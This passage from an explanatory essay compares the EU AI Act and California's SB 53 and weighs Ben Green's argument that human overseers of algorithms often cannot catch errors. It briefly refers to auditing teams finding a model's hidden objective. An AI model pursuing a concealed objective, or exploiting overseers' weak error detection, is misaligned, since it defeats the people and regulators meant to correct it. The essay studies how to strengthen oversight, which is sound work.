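The rules for general-purpose models are stronger, because the AI Office can ask for information that the public never sees and the Commission can act on it. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and its staff may need the kind of access that helped three of the four teams find the hidden objective. In some circumstances, the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

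Under SB 53 anyone can read the reports, but the state has less power over the models. The attorney general can penalise a large developer for failing to publish, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. If an honest report describes a serious risk, the law doesn't let the state withdraw the model on that basis. A company that promises little in its framework also has fewer commitments to break, although critics can see how little it promised.

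Neither law would necessarily have required the most useful figures in the child-safety card. SB 53's risk summaries cover catastrophes such as mass casualties, and a form about a general-purpose model's design and training would not show how often a classifier misses images of Black children.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

Article 14 assumes that a properly equipped person can notice when an AI system is wrong. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Green argues that such policies also do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and to blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

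Much of the experimental evidence supports Green. People who saw the formula behind a price estimate were worse at correcting an obvious error, and explanations made fraud analysts more confident without making them more accurate. A bank could give its loan officers the instructions that Article 13 requires and a button for overruling the model, and they might still approve nearly everything it recommends.

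A defender of Article 14 can reply that it requires more than a person who can stop the system. The system's maker must design it for oversight, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of relying on a system too much. People in the maze experiments also caught more of the AI's mistakes when its explanation made those mistakes easy to see. Removing the human overseer would not make the system more accurate, and it would leave nobody to stop it.

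This reply works for only some systems. A loan officer can use the payslip in the file to check whether a model has misread an applicant's income, but can't tell from one application whether the model is too harsh on a whole group of applicants. An auditor or regulator would have to examine many decisions together to find that out.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting one. The public and its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it.

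Other organisations could collect the same kind of evidence. A hospital could take 500 old cases, plant errors in the model's recommendations for 50 of them, and ask its doctors to review all 500. If the doctors caught only ten of the errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 11% and 33%, and the hospital would know not to rely on them to catch the model's mistakes.
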